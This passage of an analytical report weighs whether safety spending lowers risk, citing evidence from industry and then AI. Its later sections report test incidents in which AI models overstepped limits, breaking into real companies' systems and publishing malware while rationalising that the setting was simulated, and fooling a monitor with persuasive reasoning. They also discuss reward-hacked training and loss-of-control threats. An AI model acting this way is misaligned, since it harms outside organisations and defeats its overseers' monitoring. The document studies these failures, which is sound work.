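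Hausman also warns that the result depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Owners would not pay the full cost of a catastrophe, so their own incentives to keep plants safe are too weak, and they might skip repairs on a plant that is about to close. She could not measure the risk of a catastrophe, so she had to assume that it rises and falls with the smaller events.

Other research suggests that the quality of regulation matters. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later reported fewer safety events. The reviews may have caught problems, but reactors with long reviews may also have differed in ways that the analysis missed. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) found that regulators tend to send less experienced inspectors to plants far from their regional offices. Doubling an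 inspector's experience raised the emergency training scores of a plant's staff by 0.3 percentage points. This effect is small and concerns test scores rather than accidents, but inspectors' experience is not part of any plant's safety budget.

### Security precautions and breaches

Gordon and Loeb's model assumes that spending on information security makes a breach less likely, but the raw data often seem to show the opposite. In *SoK*, a review of cyber risk research, Woods and Böhme explain that simple statistics can link more security spending to more successful attacks because they don't account for how attractive and exposed a target is. Firms also tend to buy protection after an attack.

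Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, show how much this can distort the results. They used an official survey in which Israeli firms reported which of 20 precautions they had in place, such as two-factor authentication, and whether they had handled a cyberattack in the past year. In a simple comparison of 993 firms, each additional precaution was associated with a 2.3 percentage point *higher* chance of an incident.

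To correct for this, Gandal and colleagues looked for differences in precautions that recent attacks had not caused. The government had published security guidance in 2017, two years before the period the survey covered, and 384 of the firms said they had fully implemented it. These firms had probably adopted their precautions earlier. Using only the differences in precautions associated with implementing the guidance, the researchers estimated that each additional precaution *lowered* the chance of an incident by 4.7 percentage points. For the firms most at risk, going from 13 precautions to 18 reduced the estimated chance from 81 to 58 percent. The estimate is imprecise, and it measures the effect of adding precautions rather than of spending more.

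The method used by Gandal and colleagues also assumes that implementing the guidance helps only by increasing the number of precautions. They interpret implementing it as a sign that a firm is vigilant. But a vigilant firm may also set up its software properly and respond to warnings, and then their estimate of the precautions' effect would include some of the benefit of that work. Their figures for six basic precautions are at least consistent with this.

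| Share of firms that handled an incident | Fully implemented the guidance | Did not fully implement it |
|---|---|---|
| Used all six basic precautions | 47% | 65% |
| Did not use all six | 38% | 41% |

Firms with the same six precautions had very different rates of incidents. The difference could be due to vigilance, or to many of the firms with a 65 percent rate adopting their precautions only after an attack. The survey also counted failed attacks, so a firm that was good at detecting them would report more incidents.

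Evidence from American hospitals comes closer to testing the effect of spending. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) studied these hospitals partly because the law requires them to spend a minimum amount on information security. Roddel (2018), in *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows*, summarizes their results for nearly every hospital in the country between 2005 and 2013. Hospitals with more security systems did not have fewer breaches overall. The systems helped only hospitals that also changed how people worked, and the benefits took time to appear. However, the researchers inferred which hospitals these were from characteristics such as size and age, and did not observe how staff used the systems.

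The timing of investments also seems to matter. Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* describes a study of 2,386 hospitals over five years, in which investments hospitals made before a breach were associated with fewer failures than those they made in response to one.

Other studies divide the hospitals differently. In *The Roles of IT Strategies and Security Investments*, Li, Yoo and Kettinger found that security investment reduced breaches at hospitals that relied less on digital systems but increased them at highly digitalized ones. Gorkhali, Chowdhury and Diouf (2025) found no significant effect unless a hospital had joined a health information exchange, a network for sharing patients' records. The effect of spending varies in all these studies, but the researchers attribute the variation to different things. Researchers who divide hospitals in enough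 ways will sometimes find, by chance alone, a group in which spending appears to work, so it is too early to say which differences matter.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing had plenty of money in 2018, when it made a profit of more than $10 billion and spent $9 billion buying back its own shares. That October, a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, and another crashed in Ethiopia the following March, killing 346 people in all. Boeing had delivered 376 of the aircraft by February 2019 and had orders for another 4,636, according to INSEAD Knowledge.

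The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

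In a September 2020 report on its investigation, a US House committee blamed mistaken design assumptions, commercial pressure and weak oversight. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize a fault in MCAS and respond within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted to promise airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training on the MAX. It had agreed to cut the price for Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots did need that training. It also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees.

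Some of the missing protection would have been cheap. The aircraft already had a second sensor, and Boeing's later redesign made the software compare the two. Simulator training and a delay to the launch would have cost more. An economist who counts the training and delay as safety effort can say Boeing spent too little on safety, but this was not visible in its profits. The case shows that a rich company can make such mistakes, but it doesn't show that rich companies make them more often than poor ones.

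### How much depends on the organization

Building sites that spend more on safety tend to lose fewer days once researchers account for how dangerous the work is, and small airlines have more accidents after unprofitable years. But money isn't always enough. Boeing had plenty of it and still had accidents, and many hospitals bought security systems without reducing breaches. These results best fit the view that money reduces risk by different amounts in different organizations, and by very little in some. That makes it hard to defend the claim that the same spending gives the same risk everywhere.

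However, only the construction and hospital studies tried to measure differences between organizations, and only crudely. They also don't provide a number a modeller could safely use. Suppose extra spending cuts accidents by 40 percent in half of an industry's firms and does nothing in the rest. If the two halves start with equal numbers of accidents, a study of the whole industry would report a 20 percent reduction, which is wrong for every firm. Nearly all of these data also concern accidents common enough to count, while the AI models are about a catastrophe that has never happened.

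## Whether AI safety belongs to the model or to the system around it

In 2026, AI models under test broke into the computer systems of real companies. These accidents bear on an older argument about whether a model can be safe or unsafe by itself, or only as part of the system in which people use it. The answer determines whether a developer can build safety into a model once and ship it with every copy, or whether every organization that tests or uses the model has to produce it again.

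### The case against safe models

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that most questions about AI safety can't be answered without specifying who is using a model and for what. One example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an e-mail that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or file. The e-mail may mention only an urgent deadline and an attachment. The danger is in the attachment, which the model that wrote the e-mail has no access to. An honest colleague could send the same words, so a model would have to refuse to write e-mails at all to avoid writing phishing e-mails.

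Suppose a model receives a million requests for short work e-mails, and 1,000 of them come from criminals. If the requests look alike, refusing a tenth of them stops about 100 criminals and turns away 99,900 honest users. More safety research on the model cannot improve that ratio, because the requests don't contain the information needed to tell the two groups apart. An e-mail scanner can get that information by checking the link in the e-mail. In Jones's formula for spending on AI risk, this danger would belong to the share that a developer's money cannot remove.

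Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model, where attackers try to use its output. They also want outsiders to lead the search for dangerous uses. A developer that finds a misuse it cannot prevent has to admit that it is releasing the model anyway, so it has a reason not to look. They acknowledge that defences outside the model impose large costs on the rest of society. A measure of safety effort that counts only the developer's spending omits those costs.

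Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents. They also accept that some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model should refuse to produce it.

### Lessons from older disasters

Kroll and colleagues write mainly about accidents. They find six problems that recur in past disasters and look for them in the AI industry.

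| Recurring problem | Earlier case | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimating risk | Three Mile Island | Developers treat benchmark scores as evidence of safety |
| Rewarding growth and speed | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers cannot veto a release |
| Constant rush | The submarine *Scorpion*, lost after the US Navy cut short its overhaul | Companies release models in rapid cycles |
| Suppressing bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Companies sideline research on harms |
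| Assuming that safe parts make a safe system | Chernobyl | Companies rely on filters in place of wider controls |
| Passing responsibility to operators | A fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 | Companies blame the person who was supposed to check the AI's work |

Silicon Valley Bank is the most useful case here because it had paid for protection. Its risk department ran a test that showed how badly a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank, then changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, interest rates rose, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The bank's spending had produced a correct warning, but the bank had a culture of rejecting information that threatened its growth.

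Kroll and colleagues don't think a company can simply buy a better culture. They cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues saw the dissent as a formality. Their most encouraging example is the "error budget" that large technology companies use to keep their online services running. Managers agree in advance how much downtime they will accept, and if a service exceeds it, new features have to wait. Managers can usually override the rule, but the companies deliberately make this difficult. The main drawback of the arrangement is therefore that it delays new features.

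An online service loses customers when it fails, so its owner has a strong reason to keep a promise of reliability. Kroll and colleagues accept that when safety conflicts with a company's interests, regulators or others outside the company must press it to act safely. Their comparison shows that familiar problems also exist in AI companies, but it doesn't measure how much risk each one adds. They say more research is needed on whether particular governance practices actually improve safety.

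### When the model is the right place to act

Even if safety depends on context, changing the model may often be the best way to improve safety. A developer can change the model, the product built around it, or the setting where people use it, and the best choice depends on the danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor's correction to their essay supports this reply. They had first listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as an exception to their rule. A reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject consented, just as it cannot determine whether an e-mail will be used for phishing. Yet many developers make their models refuse to generate any nude images, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider that a worthwhile trade-off. The model lacks the relevant information in both cases, but society would lose much more if models stopped writing e-mails than if they stopped generating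 nude images.

The argument also depends on the model having little context. A model asked to write one e-mail has only that request, but an *AI agent*, a model that carries out a long task by itself, also opens websites, reads files and receives the results of its own actions. As an agent performs more of a task, it has more context, and safety depends more on how it uses that context.

### Tests that entered real systems

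In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Anthropic, another AI company, then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which the company's Claude models had entered outside organizations' systems. Anthropic found a fourth in August, then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

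In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner company that built the tests, had left the connection open without either company knowing. The four models responded differently to what they found.

| Model | How it interpreted the real systems | What it did |
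|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | As machines set up for the exercise | Tried to abandon the task, could not, and entered outside systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | As a real company that was part of the exercise | Continued its attack in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | As a simulation, despite strong evidence against this | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems |
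| Internal research model | As a copy of the internet, until it recognized a real target | Entered a company's systems, then stopped |

Other developers have had similar accidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test. Google has confirmed that its own model entered companies' systems.

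### The explanation from the system

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. Security experts drew a similar lesson in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026).

Leveson's theory fits this reading well. Anthropic, its partner and the model all started with the same false process model, in which the test was sealed. The model soon received evidence that it wasn't, but the people had no feedback to correct them. The early version of Opus 4.6 also lacked a working way to stop, so one of the few safe actions it attempted had no effect.

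Most of the missing precautions would have cost little money. Somebody could have checked the connection before each test or watched the records as they came in. The instructions could have listed which systems the model was allowed to attack, and Anthropic thinks this alone would probably have kept the model off the internet.

Anthropic was making a large safety effort at the time, but, as with Mars Polar Lander, the effort did not correct a false assumption. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had begun a campaign in April to strengthen its defences. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused work on most new features. But the campaign did not cover the tests, especially those run by outside partners, where the company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the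 set-up of the test environment.

The Next Web sees the incidents as a problem with the supply of tests, because one partner had built all four of Anthropic's tests and the outlet had earlier traced breaches at three laboratories to one vendor. In Sagan's terms, this is a common-cause failure. Hiring the same specialist can improve every laboratory's tests but can also introduce the same flaw into all of them.

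The harm also came from safety work. Developers run these tests to learn how dangerous a model is before they release it, and they switch off some safeguards to measure its full ability. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs, and six led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, twice as many tests would cause twice as many break-ins. This is a modern example of a safeguard causing an accident, and it counts against the claim that more safety effort always lowers risk. The tests may still have reduced risk overall, because a company that skipped them would release models without knowing what they could do.

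### The explanation from the model

In September, Anthropic changed its verdict and judged the models' behavior misaligned. It said its July account had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

The new assessment rests partly on experiments. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 at points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the events that led up to it. These copies were much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had pursued its task recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, which Anthropic calls "biased reasoning".

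Opus 4.7 was easier to correct: it went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized it. Better instructions might therefore have prevented its incident, but they would protect less well against Mythos 5. The internal research model stopped by itself, which made it look the best behaved of the four, but it usually continued when researchers reran it from earlier points, so its stopping may have been luck.

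An incident at the UK AI Security Institute is harder to explain as an operational mistake, because the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test. The model then took a series of unauthorized actions. A systems engineer could still ask why the institute's controls allowed them.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran its models through it. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 33 percent for the newer Mythos 5.1, 31 percent for Opus 5 and 12 percent for Sonnet 5. The choice of model made a large difference when the surroundings were similar. The exact rates are less informative, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior. In all the harmful runs, the models had also correctly concluded that the situation was at least partly fake.

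Nearly everything known about these incidents comes from the company responsible for them. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, investigate with access to records and staff.

### How the two explanations combine

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been sealed off from the internet, and also that its models should behave well when other protections fail. These judgments are compatible. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests, and each model acts harmfully in a fixed share of the tests accidentally left open to the internet.

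| Share of tests accidentally open | Incidents if the model acts harmfully in 80% of open tests | Incidents if it does so in 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 6 |
| 1% | 8 | 3 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Switching to the better model prevents ten incidents if 2 percent of the tests are open, five if 1 percent are open, and none if all are sealed. The value of the better model therefore depends on how well the company runs its tests, and a single spending total doesn't show this.

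The open connection doesn't explain why one model stopped and another carried on. An explanation based only on the models would also be incomplete, because a simple check could have protected the outside companies from all four models.

### Good aims as knowledge that others can copy

The best argument for treating safety as an input concerns training. A method that reliably gave models good aims would be knowledge, which research money can produce. Any number of developers could use that method, whereas a careful inspector protects one plant at a time. If the method cost $500 million to find and ten developers adopted it, the research would cost $50 million per developer, and an eleventh could use it without repeating the work.

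Such a method would also weaken the objection that organizations differ. A model that always stopped when it met a real target would protect outsiders even during a badly run test. A finished model doesn't become careless over time, as people do.

There is some evidence that training can do this. Anthropic found that adding more training exercises aimed at alignment reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Its researchers also deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that had rewarded, or could reward, cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, this model carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while eight of the company's ordinary models never did. Training can clearly make this kind of behavior much worse, and can probably also reduce it.

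However, progress has not been steady. In the simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted harmfully in 21 and 22 percent of runs, less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns against using these results to rank its models precisely, and the newer models did better on several other tests. But the results don't show that models get safer with each year's research.

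Good training also depends on the organization that does it. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training exercises faster than it could check them. When automated checks flagged an exercise, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warning as a false alarm, and flawed exercises stayed in use. In April, the company stopped all changes to its exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. In February, it had discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs of cheating.

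Systems engineers study production pressure, ignored warnings and the authority to stop work. A rival that copied Anthropic's methods but never stopped to fix its exercises could end up with a worse model. So a model's aims are partly a product of the organization that trained it, and the choice between "model" and "system" is less clear than it first appears. But Anthropic only suspects that flawed exercises contributed to the incidents and has not shown that they caused them. It found no single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, which did not become more common as training went on.

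Developers also have to adopt what others have learned. In July 2026, the research organization FAR.AI compared developers' safeguards and proposed a minimum standard of defences that some developers already use. The basic knowledge needed to meet it therefore exists. A developer with weaker safeguards may lack the money or staff to install these defences, or may have chosen not to because safeguards can slow a product down or turn away legitimate customers.

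Comparing safeguards is not enough to separate these reasons. It would also help to know whether developers with similar resources had similar results. If a rich company did worse than a poor one, lack of money would be an unlikely explanation. Anthropic's incidents suggest that a company may also be able to afford a precaution and have no objection to it, but fail to notice where it is missing.

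### Whether losing control of an AI resembles a plant accident

Engineers and AI researchers mean different things by "loss of control". In Leveson's theory, people lose control whenever a system leaves its safe limits, even if they regain it a minute later. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report used the phrase for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 test incidents were losses of control in Leveson's sense but not in the report's.

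The comparison with a plant accident fits these incidents well. Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing aims beyond their assigned task, hiding their actions or working together. The company could also study what happened and change its procedures, as an airline does after a crash.

The systems approach works less well for a very capable model with aims of its own. A chemical reactor can behave in surprising ways, but it doesn't look for weaknesses in the building that contains it. OpenAI's models found an unknown flaw in a test environment that was supposed to be sealed. In the table above, the share of open tests is the same for both models, but a model that can make its own openings would change that share.

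A model can also weaken the safeguards that watch it. When Anthropic tested one set of monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitors missed it because the model's written reasoning persuaded them that the setting was simulated. A relief valve's failure rate may depend on heat or pressure, but a monitor's can also depend on how persuasive the model is. A monitor that misses one in 1,000 harmful actions by a weak model could miss many more by a persuasive one, so tests on today's models may overstate how well the monitor will work later.

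Organizations have faced a similar problem, because people also hide mistakes and resist orders. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out that a chief executive controls thousands of people who together know far more than any one person. But they add that AI may differ greatly from people in its speed and in how widely it can deceive. They leave open whether Leveson's methods would work on an AI much more capable than people. They suggest that if no arrangement could control such a system, an analysis might still show its designers that they should not build it.

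Kroll and colleagues reject the question because they think speculation about future AI distracts from harms that are already happening. That is a reason to study present systems, but it doesn't show that future ones will fail in the same way. We can probably learn a lot from past disasters about how a company could overlook a dangerous model, but little about what the model would do next.

### What STPA has found in advanced AI systems

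STPA, Leveson's method for finding unsafe actions and their causes, offers a practical test of the systems view. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to a hypothetical AI company that uses an AI agent of unknown trustworthiness for its own research. The aim was to prevent theft of the company's confidential work.

The analysis listed 18 hazards, and Mylius traced one of them to possible causes. Some were technical, such as an instruction that fails without anyone knowing. Others were human, such as a reviewer whom the agent persuades to approve its work. In the most relevant case here, the cause is organizational: staff detect an attempted theft but delay shutting the agent down because the company wants to finish its research and the security team lacks the authority to insist. A larger security budget would not remove that cause unless the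 company also changed who could order a shutdown.

Mylius argues that less structured methods could miss such causes and that STPA need not be expensive. In a trial at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that had probably contributed to at least four major incidents, though that trial concerned the reliability of online services rather than AI safety. Mylius's own study started from a published outline of a safety argument that was not meant to be complete. No second team analyzed the same problem with a different method, so the study cannot show how much STPA added. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes, and recommends a trial on a real developer's system.

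Barrett and colleagues took a more general approach, listing ways that control could fail in the simplest arrangement, where people control a system that contains an AI. For example, the AI may act faster than people can respond, or it may follow instructions only when they don't conflict with its own goals. Safety staff can use the list as prompts when they analyse a particular system, and the study demonstrates this on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The study doesn't cover groups of AI agents, AI that improves itself, or the managers and regulators above the people in charge. It also doesn't address how to give an AI good aims or compare STPA with other methods.

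Neither study tested whether a company that used STPA would have fewer accidents. Both studies' scopes would also have excluded the 2026 test incidents. Mylius drew the system boundary around the AI company and considered only the period after deployment, while Barrett and colleagues considered only systems in operation. Anthropic's models entered real systems before release, during tests that another company had built. To anticipate this, an analyst would have had to include that company in the diagram and ask how Anthropic would know that the tests were isolated from real systems.

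## What happens to the AI models when organization is added

The published models of AI catastrophe leave out organizational details, such as testing partners and reviewers who lack the authority to stop a release. One extra variable can represent these details: organizational quality, or how well an organization turns resources into safe behavior. Adding it to the models, one assumption at a time, shows which conclusions depend on leaving it out. The altered models are illustrations made up for this comparison, not published results, and their numbers are not estimates of real risk.

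### A race between badly organized teams

In the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, teams that know nothing about anyone's capability choose a level of precaution s = μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, e is their enmity and μ is the importance of ability. The winner's AI turns out well with probability s. When e = μ = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5, so the risk of a bad outcome is 50 percent.

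Now let the winner's AI turn out well with probability qs, where q is organizational quality on a scale from 0 to 1. In the original race, a team that cut its precautions by a small amount, ε, had an expected gain of εse/μ from a better chance of winning and an expected loss of ε/n from a less safe victory. Both are now multiplied by q, so in equilibrium

qse/μ = q/n.

The q cancels and leaves s = μ/(en), as before. Two teams still choose s = 0.5, but if q = 0.8, the winner succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the risk is 60 percent instead of 50.

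Bad organization therefore adds risk without changing how much care the teams take. A regulator who saw only their precautions couldn't tell the two races apart. The teams also don't race harder when organization improves, so raising q from 0.8 to 1 lowers risk by the full ten points.

This result assumes that the teams are equally well organized, or that e = 1. If teams differ and enmity is below 1, a badly organized team has some reason to let a better-organized one win, so it takes more care, but only if it knows that it is badly organized.

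In this version good organization has no downside, so every team would choose q = 1 rather than 0.8. In practice, a reviewer who can stop a release slows the team down. If each team chooses q as well as s, and raising either slows it down by the same amount, the same reasoning gives q = s = μ/(en). With two teams, each chooses 0.5 for both, so the winner succeeds with probability 0.25 and the risk is 75 percent. Competition now weakens organization as well as precautions, much as schedule pressure did at NASA.

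### Precautions that depend on one another

The shape of the risk function matters too. Suppose a team avoids disaster only if its tests detect a dangerous flaw and its staff then fix the flaw correctly. If each step works with probability s, both work with probability s². Lowering s by ε now reduces the probability of success by about 2sε, so the expected loss is 2sε/n. The expected gain is εs²e/μ. Setting them equal gives

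s = 2μ/(en),

up to a maximum of 1.

| Probability that the winner's AI turns out well (e = μ = 1) | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| s, the published version | 50% | 80% |
| 0.8s | 60% | 84% |
| qs, when teams choose both and both cost speed | 75% | 96% |
| s² | 0% | 84% |

In the last version, teams take twice as much care because cutting corners weakens both steps at once, but partial care protects less than it did before. With two teams, the extra care removes the risk entirely. With four, the two formulas give the same risk, 75 percent. With five, the extra care doesn't make up for the weaker protection.

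So a researcher who asked whether interdependent precautions make a race safer would get one answer for two teams and the opposite answer for five. Nobody has measured real developers' precautions on a scale from 0 to 1, so there is no evidence about which formula is more accurate.

### A ceiling that money cannot raise

Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. Suppose instead that bad organization caps the probability of safety at c, and that compute cannot raise this cap. If σ is the probability of avoiding a disaster in the original model, the probability is now cσ.

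The developers' choices change in a simple way. In the original model, a developer that wins with probability w, would lose d in a disaster and buys X units of compute at price r has an expected payoff of

σ(w + d) − d − rX.

With a ceiling of c, the first term becomes cσ(w + d). Dividing the whole payoff by c doesn't change which choice is best, and it gives the original formula with the price r/c in place of r and a different constant. A ceiling of 0.9 has the same effect on behavior as an 11 percent rise in the price of compute.

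A large enough subsidy can overcome that rise, so σ still tends to 1, but the actual probability of safety tends to c. With c = 0.9, the risk never falls below 10 percent. If each of two developers has its own ceiling of 0.9 and either can cause a disaster, the limit is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which leaves a risk of 19 percent.

Organization could also enter through A, the productivity with which a developer turns compute into safety. Halving A cuts the odds in favor of safety from 4:1 to 2:1. In the paper's main example, a developer can restore the old odds by quadrupling its safety compute while keeping performance the same, so the subsidy result still holds in full. The result therefore depends on whether more money can make up for bad organization, which can't be determined from the model. Mars Polar Lander seems to have been closer to a ceiling, since JPL's extra experts did not reduce its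 risk.

Gan ran a similar test by scaling the productivity of safety research up and down. At three quarters of the original value, racing laboratories put as much compute into capability research as the model allows, and the risk rises from 75 to 89 percent. At twice the original value, the risk is 44 percent. Unlike the teams in the qs race, Gan's laboratories respond to better protection by racing faster, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. Under the common rule on pace, the risk stays between 3.5 and 7.4 percent throughout.

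That low figure depends on safety knowledge being able to reduce the hazard rate almost to nothing. Gan multiplies the hazard rate by e^(−S), where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Suppose a tenth of the danger is beyond the reach of that knowledge, because staff don't apply what researchers have learned. The multiplier becomes

0.1 + 0.9e^(−S).

If capability follows the same two paths as before, the risk from racing rises from 75 to about 83 percent. The risk under the common rule rises from 5.8 to about 54 percent, because 69 months of learning do not reduce the remaining tenth. Slowing down still helps a great deal, but it now lowers the risk by about 29 percentage points instead of 69.

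### When the best budget is zero

Jones measures the effectiveness of spending by ξ, the share of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on it. The first dollar is worth spending only if it prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. With the baseline values for everything else, this requires

−10 ln(1 − ξ) × 0.005 × 122 > 1.

The 10 is the number of years, 0.005 is the removable risk, and 122 is the discounted value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

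| ξ | Expected loss prevented by the first dollar | Best spending (share of GDP per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (baseline) | $4.23 | 15.8% |
| 0.2 | $1.36 | 7.2% |
| 0.15 | $0.99 | Zero |
| 0.1 | $0.64 | Zero |

Jones also points out that a fivefold fall in effectiveness would make the best budget zero. These figures follow Jones's accounting, which appears to include only one year's cost. Counting all ten years would raise the threshold from about 15 to about 81 percent.

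This result can mislead because spending could be ineffective for different reasons. Perhaps nobody knows how to make AI safer, in which case it makes sense to keep the money. Or perhaps developers buy tests and ignore the results, in which case a systems engineer would want to reorganize the developers before deciding how much to spend. The model doesn't distinguish these cases, because ξ is a constant that nobody in the model can change. If reorganizing raised ξ from 0.1 to 0.5, the best budget would rise from zero to 15.8 percent of GDP.

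According to the reduced-form defence, the risk function describes the best plan at each cost, so it already includes plans that begin with reorganization, and a low ξ means that even those plans achieve little. This is correct in principle, but someone who estimated ξ from the results of past safety budgets would fall into the trap, because they would be measuring existing organizations rather than the best plan.

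### Organization as a second input

Economists answer more directly by giving the model two inputs. A *safety production function* gives the level of safety obtained from given amounts of inputs, one of which can be organizational quality. Two inputs are *complements* if more of one makes the other more useful.

For example, suppose a flaw in a new model will cause $1 billion of damage unless the company fixes it. Tests detect the flaw with probability m, and managers act on the result with probability q, so the company prevents the damage with probability mq. If m = 0.5 and q = 0.2, that probability is 10 percent. Better tests would cost $100 million and raise m to 0.9, which would raise the probability to 18 percent. The increase of 8 percentage points is worth only $80 million, so the company shouldn't buy the tests.

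Now the company gives its test team the authority to stop a release, and q rises to 0.8. The probability is 40 percent with the old tests and would be 72 percent with the better ones, an improvement worth $320 million. The purchase that was a waste of money before the reorganization is now a bargain, and a model with both inputs would show that the reorganization should come first.

*Weakest-link production* is an extreme case, in which the total depends on the smallest contribution. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied this rule for goods that several people provide together, such as a community's defences. He also studied the best-shot rule, under which the total depends on the largest contribution. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied both rules to computer systems, along with the usual assumption that the total is the sum of the contributions.

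The choice of rule can determine whether a subsidy has any effect. Suppose an AI developer and its contractor would each lose $100 million if their system failed. With x units of care, the system works with probability x/(1 + x). A unit of care costs the developer $4 million and the contractor $25 million. Each wants to add care until another unit would cost more than it saves, which is the point where 100/(1 + x)² equals the price of a unit in millions of dollars. The developer therefore wants 4 units and the contractor wants 1.

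| | Contributions add up | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| Who provides care | The developer provides 4 units and the contractor none | Each provides 1 unit |
| Probability that the system works | 80% | 50% |
| Probability if a subsidy cuts the developer's price to $1 million | 90% | 50% |

In the weakest-link case, the developer gains nothing by being more careful than its contractor, so the subsidy is useless. A subsidy that cut the contractor's price to $4 million would raise the probability to 80 percent. These are the best outcomes the two can reach without an agreement. They could also remain at a lower level, since neither has a reason to be more careful than the other.

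Varian also found that making the parties pay for whatever harm results is generally not enough in a weakest-link system. A court has to set a standard of care that each party must meet, so somebody has to inspect what each one does.

Kremer (1993) proposed a less extreme formula in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named after the rubber seals that failed on Challenger. Kremer describes production as a series of tasks in which one mistake can ruin the product, and multiplies the quality of all the tasks together. If a product requires ten tasks and workers do each correctly 99 percent of the time, about 90 percent of the products are good. If they do each correctly 95 percent of the time, only about 60 percent are.

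Raising the quality of one task from 95 to 99 percent adds 3.7 percentage points if the other nine tasks are at 99 percent, but only 0.5 points if they are at 80 percent. Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre cooks cannot do the job of one good one.

The qs race and the ceiling on Jensen and colleagues' model are both O-ring functions with two tasks. If real safety works this way, well-run companies get the most safety from each dollar and have the most reason to spend more. Studies that compare companies' budgets with their accidents would then attribute to spending some of the safety that comes from good organization.

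Some safeguards work as backups instead, so either one alone can prevent the accident. The table compares the two arrangements when extra money raises a purchased safeguard's reliability from 50 to 80 percent.

| Reliability of the organization | Gain if both must work | Gain if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 points | 15 points |
| 80% | 24 points | 6 points |

Money does more good in a well-run organization if safety requires both spending and good organization, but more good in a badly run one if either is enough, as in the earlier example of budget cuts at two space projects. Feng's building sites and the American hospitals that bought security systems look more like the first case, because spending seemed to help most where people also worked safely. But that evidence is weak, and a real developer probably has some safeguards that need both and some that need only one.

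### What a second input does not repair

Adding organizational quality, q, addresses the claim that the same spending produces the same risk in any organization. It does less to address the claim that one number can sum up safety effort, because q is also one number. Kroll and colleagues argue that risk depends on the structure of a system and that defences have to go where they matter most. A company can be careful in some areas of its work and careless in others. For example, Anthropic's campaign to strengthen its defences did not cover the tests in which its models broke into other companies' systems.

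A fixed q also leaves out drift. A modeller could approximate it by letting organizational quality decline at a constant rate. If quality fell by 10 percent a year from 0.8, it would be about 0.58 after three years, and the risk in the two-team race would rise from 60 to 71 percent. But the rate of the drift Rasmussen described varies with pressure from costs and schedules, so drift would probably be faster in a closer race.

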